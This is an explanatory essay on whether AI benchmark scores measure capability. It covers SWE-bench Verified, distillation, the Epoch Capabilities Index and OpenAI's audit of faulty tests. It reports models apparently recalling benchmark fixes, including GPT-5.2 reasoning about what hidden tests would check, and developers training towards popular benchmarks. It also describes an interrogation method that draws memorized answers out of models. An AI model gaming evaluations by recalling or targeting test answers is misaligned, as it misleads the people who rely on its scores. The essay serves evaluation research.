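# Whether AI benchmark scores measure capability, and how benchmark skills pass to smaller models by distillation

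## What a benchmark score records and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be school arithmetic, science questions or repairs to real software. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and policymakers use them to judge which models are better and how fast the field is moving. Most of these readers care about capability, meaning what a model can do across a range of tasks, including tasks it never trained on. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that AI researchers often report benchmark scores and capability as if they were synonymous, so that a good result on a set of mathematics problems becomes a claim about mathematical reasoning. That inference is sometimes safe, depending on how the score came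 about.

### From a bug report to a percentage

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that many claims about AI and programming now rely on. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers discuss code and store each project's files in a repository. A user who finds a bug writes an issue describing it. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

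For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The average issue is 195 words, the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. In one task that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a good example, a user reports that kernS, a function in the symbolic algebra library SymPy, crashes when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The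 fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the right one. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one pass-to-pass test scores the same as no patch.

Most published scores now refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. Later audits still found faulty tests and fixes that models had memorized among the remaining tasks. When the original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores on Verified more recently rose from 40% to above 80% in one year.

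The headline figure is normally pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a task, averaged over all tasks. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): generate n attempts, count the c that pass the tests, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. Take a task on which a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know which of these they are looking at.

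Even a clean pass@1 score is a coarse measure. A model that solves 350 of 500 tasks scores 70%, and if the 500 are a random draw from a larger pool of similar bugs, the standard error is about two points. Two models three points apart could easily swap places on a different 500. Equal gains in score also don't mark equal gains in ability, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues for benchmarks at large. In SWE-bench Verified, this is because the tasks vary in difficulty. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that annotators rated 39% of the tasks as fixes of under 15 minutes for an engineer who knows the code and another 52% as 15 minutes to an hour. Only three tasks got an estimate above four hours. The same ten-point gain can therefore come from a few dozen trivial repairs or from the hardest tasks.

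### The software around the model

In the 2023 experiments, a simple search program selected files and pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in a single response. Today's models mostly work as agents. They open files, run commands, look at the output and try again. This requires a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies the tools, runs the loop of actions and sets the format the model must use to request each action. The full record of messages, tool calls and results on one task is called a trajectory. Anthropic says that anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

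The scaffold has a large effect on the score. OpenAI found that GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a better one called CodeR.

### How a model picks up a benchmark's skills

Developers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In the SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues wanted to test CodeLlama, an open model, but it mostly returned placeholder text or unrelated code. So they collected 19,000 more issues from 37 other projects, along with the human fixes, and trained CodeLlama to write those fixes. The larger of the two resulting models, SWE-Llama 13b, produced a patch file that the grading program could apply 53.6% of the time, against 43.1% for Claude 2, but it resolved only 0.7% of the issues, against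 Claude 2's 2%. From this training, the model learned format compliance, which means producing output in the form the grader can read, far better than it learned to fix bugs.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without an answer to copy, a program checks the results (often by running tests), and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model has to generate the attempts itself, and this takes most of the computation.

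In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The word covers two rather different procedures. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had the student match the teacher's probabilities. A network that classifies images computes a raw score z for every possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

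q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities of wrong labels become large enough for the student to learn from. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A student that sees both probabilities learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single bias setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities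 on the other digits contained information about 3s.

The second procedure uses only the teacher's written output. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared the two procedures for machine translation. In the word-level version, the student matches the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. In the sequence-level version, the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on those translations as if they were the correct answers. These translations contain only a small part of what the teacher has learned. For German, the one translation the teacher chose for a sentence held on average only 1.3% of its total probability. The sequence-level version still worked well, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

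Outsiders can get only text from a commercial model. The companies' interfaces don't give out the probabilities that the 2015 method requires, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so "distillation" in current debates nearly always means training on text that a stronger model wrote. Researchers call this the black-box setting, and *SODA* (2026) distinguishes it from the white-box setting, where the teacher's internals are open. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) deals with the same restriction for agents that operate web pages. For coding agents, the text is usually a trajectory, which records how the teacher searched and what it changed. Training on trajectories also exposes the student repeatedly to one scaffold's commands and one output format.

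### Construct validity

Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes three accounts of it. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports how people use a score. Cronbach and Meehl define an ability by its place in a network of relations, so a reasoning test becomes more credible when its results rise and fall with those of other tests as theory predicts. Freiesleben prefers this last account for language models, arguing that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute.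 If that is right, no benchmark can be shown to be valid on its own, because the evidence has to come from other tests.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers attend to these issues. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each, they filled in a questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

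About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In choosing tasks, 12% relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% did so in part. About a fifth required structured output such as JSON, a strict data format that a model can get wrong even when its answer is right. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

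These figures involve a good deal of judgement. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most cited.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring and measure only that, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format. They should choose tasks that represent the whole field and state the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should also check for contamination and hold some tasks back, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors models make, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply this checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally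 valid for grade-school mathematics but have doubts about treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) criticise SWE-bench Verified in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They note that 46% of its tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, that the benchmark has no defence against contamination, and that people usually report its scores without error margins or any analysis of failures.

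### What a high score can mean

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to it because all of its issues and fixes are on a public website. Jimenez and colleagues checked for it early on by comparing results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones, and most other models showed just as little difference. But the set has not changed since, and half of the issues in the Verified subset date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that all current models have trained on both the repositories and the issues.

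Benchmark-like training data resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing them. For example, the 19,000 issues used to train SWE-Llama came from projects that SWE-bench doesn't use. Heavy reliance on such data is nicknamed "benchmaxxing". A model trained this way has not seen the answers, but its score may be a poor predictor of how well it does other work.

Shibaev and colleagues list the possible explanations for a high score on SWE-bench Verified and note that there is no standard way to tell them apart. But each explanation would lead to a different pattern of results if someone changed the test.

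| Explanation of the high score | Where performance should hold up | Where it should drop |
|---|---|---|
| Broad programming skill | New bugs, other coding work, other scaffolds | Nowhere in particular |
| Skill at this one kind of task | New bugs in unfamiliar projects | Other coding work, such as writing new functions |
| Adaptation to the format, workflow or scaffold | Any task in the familiar setup | The same tasks in a new setup |
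| Contamination | The published tasks | Fresh tasks of the same kind |
| A mixture | Partly everywhere | By different amounts with each change |

A drop in score is usually harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because fresh tasks may be harder than the original ones and a new scaffold may be worse than the old one.

### Three ways to read the scores

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, has the best evidence that scores track general ability. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. That agreement across unrelated subjects would be hard to explain if scores came mainly from leaked answers and test-specific tricks. The cause of the agreement is less certain.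 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives every score, from a "contingent" one, in which developers pay to improve each skill separately and happen to improve them all at once. The scores would look much the same in both. Kearns adds that the common factor statistical models extract from such data is often a stand-in for model size.

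Shibaev and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company JetBrains, argue that scores reflect exposure and targeted training so much that broad claims are unsafe. They trace how one such claim grew. Qwen3-Coder's developers reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of them closely related to SWE-bench, and described these as exceptional performance in coding and agentic work. An unrelated blog then took a single SWE-bench figure, 67% against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as a sign that Chinese models were winning. Interconnects expresses a milder doubt about scores, suspecting that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

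These two readings conflict less than they seem to. Correlations across dozens of weak and strong models show that a large gap in scores usually goes with a real gap in ability, and Shibaev and colleagues accept this. They worry about narrower comparisons, between a model and a version of it tuned for the test, or between two closely matched models. A correlation of 0.73 is low enough that scores can easily mislead in these comparisons.

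On the third reading, a score describes a model in a particular setup rather than the model alone. People who run evaluations professionally tend to take this view. Brand and Denain got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% for the same model in another scaffold. They found that some models often failed tasks solely because they couldn't call their tools correctly. Epoch AI says that the wording of the prompt and the company hosting the model can also change a result, and Anthropic has examined the effect of the test machine's memory and processing power.

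The obvious remedy is to hold the setup constant. In one view of its leaderboard, the SWE-bench team runs every model in the same bare scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Even so, the team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 reads commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 requires formal tool calls.

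## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one ability behind many scores

A shared scaffold makes two scores on the same benchmark easier to compare, but it doesn't help when two models were tested on different benchmarks. This happens often, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to put these models on one scale, with a single number for each. It can work only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as Epoch AI's correlations suggest they do.

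### One factor in a table of scores

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, behind results on different mental tests. The usual tool for finding such a thing is factor analysis, which starts from a table of test results and looks for a few hidden variables (factors) that would reproduce the correlations between the tests. In its basic form,

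x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores and f holds that model's values on the hidden factors. L holds the loadings, which say how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to a benchmark, including measurement error.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In an earlier analysis of 591 open models, which Kearns summarises, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

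Other studies find more than one underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in a sample of 29 models, although the tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes a larger set of narrower skills. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the changing population of AI systems, so the number of factors may depend as much on which models are sampled as on the models themselves.

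A strong general factor makes it harder to show that a benchmark measures a specific ability. Kearns explains that if a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning in particular, its scores should correlate much more closely with scores on other mathematics benchmarks than with scores on a history quiz. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from the same category correlate only slightly better than benchmarks from different ones. On this evidence, a high mathematics score is a fairly good sign that a model is strong overall, but a weaker sign of any separate mathematical ability.

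### From exam questions to benchmarks

The index borrows its mathematics from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also uses the theory. In its simplest version,

probability of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic function, is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit above, the chance is 73%, and two units above, it is 88%. One unit below, it is 27%.

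Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this formula to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. The index uses a model's average score on each benchmark, whereas item response theory would use its answer to each question, because only averages are available for many benchmarks. The results therefore depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count roughly double.

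Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

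### Joining benchmarks that share few models

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. The method handles these gaps by using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks.

Consider an invented example with three models and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1. Model A took only Easy and scored 88%. Model C took only Hard and scored 50%. Model B took both and scored 73% on Easy and 12% on Hard. If Easy has a difficulty of 0, B has an ability of 1, because 73% on the curve means one unit above the difficulty. A score of 12% means two units below, so Hard has a difficulty of 3. A's 88% means two units above Easy's difficulty, so A has an ability of 2. C's 50% means its ability equals Hard's difficulty, which is 3.

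| Model | Easy (difficulty 0) | Hard (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | no score; the curve gives 27% | 2 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | no score; the curve gives 95% | 50% | 3 |

C ranks above A, although its only score was much lower and the two never took the same test. This comparison depends entirely on B, the only model linking the two tests. If B's developer had trained it on tasks like those in Hard, and its score there had risen to 27%, Hard would seem to have a difficulty of 2. C's estimated ability would then drop to 2 as well, although C had not changed. With many linking models, one inflated score distorts the estimates less. This is one reason Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

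In the real calculation, the slopes are unknown too, so a computer estimates them together with the abilities and difficulties. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

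The public index now uses a Bayesian version of the same model, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. The ranges matter when models are close. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

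### How much one number predicts

A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. Over all 1,324 scores, the logistic model of Ho and colleagues has an R² of 0.86. This slightly overstates how good the index is, because the model has 253 adjustable numbers and some of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. For example, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is harder than school arithmetic, and a table of benchmark averages would show that just as well. R² within each benchmark is a fairer test of whether one ability per model is enough. It averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

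A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. The overall trend also doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units of ability a year on the paper's original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When they repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54.

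More impressively, the index also predicts a measure from outside it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond alone, a set of difficult science questions, gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than guessing the average every time, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. A few benchmarks gave better predictions than the index, but only on small sets of models (FrontierMath reached 0.97 with about ten).

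METR's models, however, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Benchmarks that cover only a narrow range of dates may agree much less. A high correlation across six years of progress is therefore good evidence that the index separates old models from new ones, but much weaker evidence that it can rank this month's releases, which is what most people want from a leaderboard.

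The selection of data also helps the index. Ho and colleagues avoided models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as those run with the many special scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified. This was reasonable for their purpose, since such systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, but it also removed the cases most likely to break the pattern.

### What the number leaves out

The remaining errors follow patterns by developer. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicts and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

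Epoch AI looked for structure in this remainder with principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on benchmarks in which agents do office work or operate a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The method needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled the empty cells with estimates from the five most similar entries, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

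Epoch AI later measured the same tendency directly. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the main index but recalculates each model's ability from its mathematics or software benchmarks alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall, and less well elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude were stronger at software than their overall value implied. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their overall values in mathematics.

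These profiles offer some evidence about why the general factor exists. If one underlying ability drove every score, Anthropic's work on coding should have improved its models' advanced mathematics too, but for several generations their mathematics improved much less than their coding. Epoch AI takes this as modest support for the "contingent" explanation, in which developers work on each skill separately.

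*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores clearly better than a single axis does, partly because the data include people. People find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and GPQA's science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The general factor therefore describes how models differ from one another, and it may have little to do with what makes a task hard for a person. The four axes are rather fragile. Only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the lab added assumptions about which people and models should be better than which.

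### Why the progress estimates leave out distilled models

Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly training methods improve. They related ability to F, the amount of computation in a model's final training run:

C = k log F + b

The constant k measures how much ability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the training method. Comparing small and large models within three families that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the computation needed to reach a given ability fell roughly sixfold each year. The uncertainty is large, with estimates from the separate families ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold.

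Distilled models would distort this calculation. A student model benefits from the computation that went into its teacher, but F counts only the student's own final training run, so its training would look more efficient than it was. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from the main analysis of training methods, though not from the index. They acknowledge that these models are hard to identify, because companies often don't disclose distillation, and even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When they included the distilled models, the estimate was about fivefold a year. They excluded the models because of how F counts computation, so the exclusion isn't evidence that distilled models have inflated scores.

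### Training towards the same tests

Benchmark scores could share a common factor even without a shared ability. If every developer trains towards the same popular benchmarks, and richer developers do more of it, the scores will rise together. Training on benchmark-like data, which researchers have suspected with GSM8K, would be enough to produce this pattern.

Ho and colleagues tested for it by dividing recent benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. Nine benchmarks from 2024 or later met this condition and had enough data, while the other group had ten benchmarks that none of the eight had reported. The team then estimated every model's ability separately from each group. The models looked 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at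 the leading edge. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could easily be chance.

This result is somewhat reassuring, but the test is crude. Reporting a benchmark score is not the same as training for the benchmark, and with 19 benchmarks only a large effect would stand out. An average over all models can also hide a few developers who train for benchmarks much more heavily than the rest. The comparison would also miss any training that raises scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks. GSO-Bench, for example, counts as unreported, but its tasks involve making software run faster, and a developer who trained heavily on repairs like those in SWE-bench might improve on it too. Epoch AI says that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models,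 whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open models and the best closed ones.

### Model size as the hidden factor

Kearns suspects that the general factor has a simpler cause and may be little more than model size, since large models beat small ones at nearly everything. To test this, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models, with under a billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking items as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and scores on it rose with model size (R² 0.47).

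Kearns then built size into the equation:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each hidden capability, and B′ is the table of scores after a transformation that straightens the S-curve. The dominant factor split into three factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and intuition about meaning, and to multi-step problems, and concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by model size.

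The results don't really support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the straightened scores but without model size, and the three factors were 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have split the factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves plenty for some other common cause to explain. Kearns's model predicted left-out tasks with less error on average than an older method based on principal components, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group of tasks. The sample is also weak because many models on that leaderboard are closely related. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 of them to 591 for that reason, whereas Kearns removed only those with missing results.

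Even if we could control for size perfectly, we would still have to interpret the result. In a school with pupils from six to sixteen, results in every subject will correlate, mostly because older pupils know more. The older pupils' knowledge is real, and large models may likewise be better at most things because they are large. But a correlation across the whole school is a poor guide to whether the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds is also the best at arithmetic. Kearns's objection is similarly strongest for comparisons between models of similar size and date.

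Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. Outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close with three tests that neuropsychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes without repeating a move, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The picture version of the pattern test alone correlated at only 0.09, but with ten models at most, that figure could be far off.

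## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: faulty tests and remembered fixes

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark scores as reported. If a test marks a correct answer wrong, or a model passes because it remembers the answer, the error affects the index's estimate. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because both kinds of error were too common. It recommended that other developers use a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

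### What the 2024 screening was for

When OpenAI made Verified, it was worried that scores were too low. In one original task that OpenAI cites, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn notices that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the fix to print a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion that the model never sees, so programming skill doesn't help the model guess it.

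Three developers reviewed each task and graded it from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. A grade of 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either scale was enough to discard the task. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many for both. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has fewer long tasks, which explains some of that rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

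The screening did not address whether models remembered the fixes. OpenAI only warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could have come from limits in the models or faults in the benchmark, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out which. Its researchers picked out the 138 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

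In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One example is the task pylint-4551. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue, a user asks for pyreverse to read type hints, so that a text parameter appears in the diagram as `a : String`. The maintainers put part of their solution in a new function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and their test file imports that function by name. A model that solves the user's problem without creating a function of that name still fails, because the test file crashes at the import line before checking anything.

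Another 18.8% had tests that checked for behaviour the issue never asked for. In sympy-18199, a user reports a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function misses it, as in the user's example of a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The maintainers' pull request closed three separate issues about this function, but the task description contains only one. Models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. A further 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous faults.

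All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three original reviewers had raised a serious objection to any of them. These faults are hard to spot by reading. For example, a test that calls a function by name looks harmless until a correct solution uses a different name and fails.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where impossible tasks would be concentrated, so it doesn't apply to the other 362. The engineers probably also never looked at tasks with tests so weak that wrong patches pass, because o3 would have passed those tests.

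### A ceiling near 84%

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass a faulty task fairly, a programmer who could fix every bug but had no inside knowledge would solve the other 418 tasks and score 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, or roughly 404 tasks, which is about 14 tasks below that limit.

This is a rough ceiling, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and some of them are only difficult. A model might guess the name `get_annotation`, for example, since it is a natural name for a function that gets annotations. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the six-point rise of the previous half-year, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had solved, so we can't tell how much of the rise they explain.

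Later scores went well above the ceiling, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaching 93.9% in spring 2026. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty. The engineers may have been too strict. If they weren't, the model was either very good at inferring what a maintainer's tests required or had memorized the fixes from its training data.

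Faulty tests matter most in comparisons between the strongest models. If two models can both solve every sound task, their scores can differ only on the faulty ones, where the model that guesses or remembers more has the advantage.

### Getting a model to recite the fix

OpenAI first suspected its own models of remembering fixes. In the task django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add it in version 4.1, and GPT-5.2 could have learned this from the release notes without seeing the benchmark. But the task is set before that version came out, so a programmer in the same position could not have known the parameter's name.

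To look for this more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal something about the task that the target hadn't been told. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions, and could also write the opening words of the target's reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had come out, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Because GPT-5 could give away the fix in its questions, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI found strong cases in all three targets, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and published one from each.

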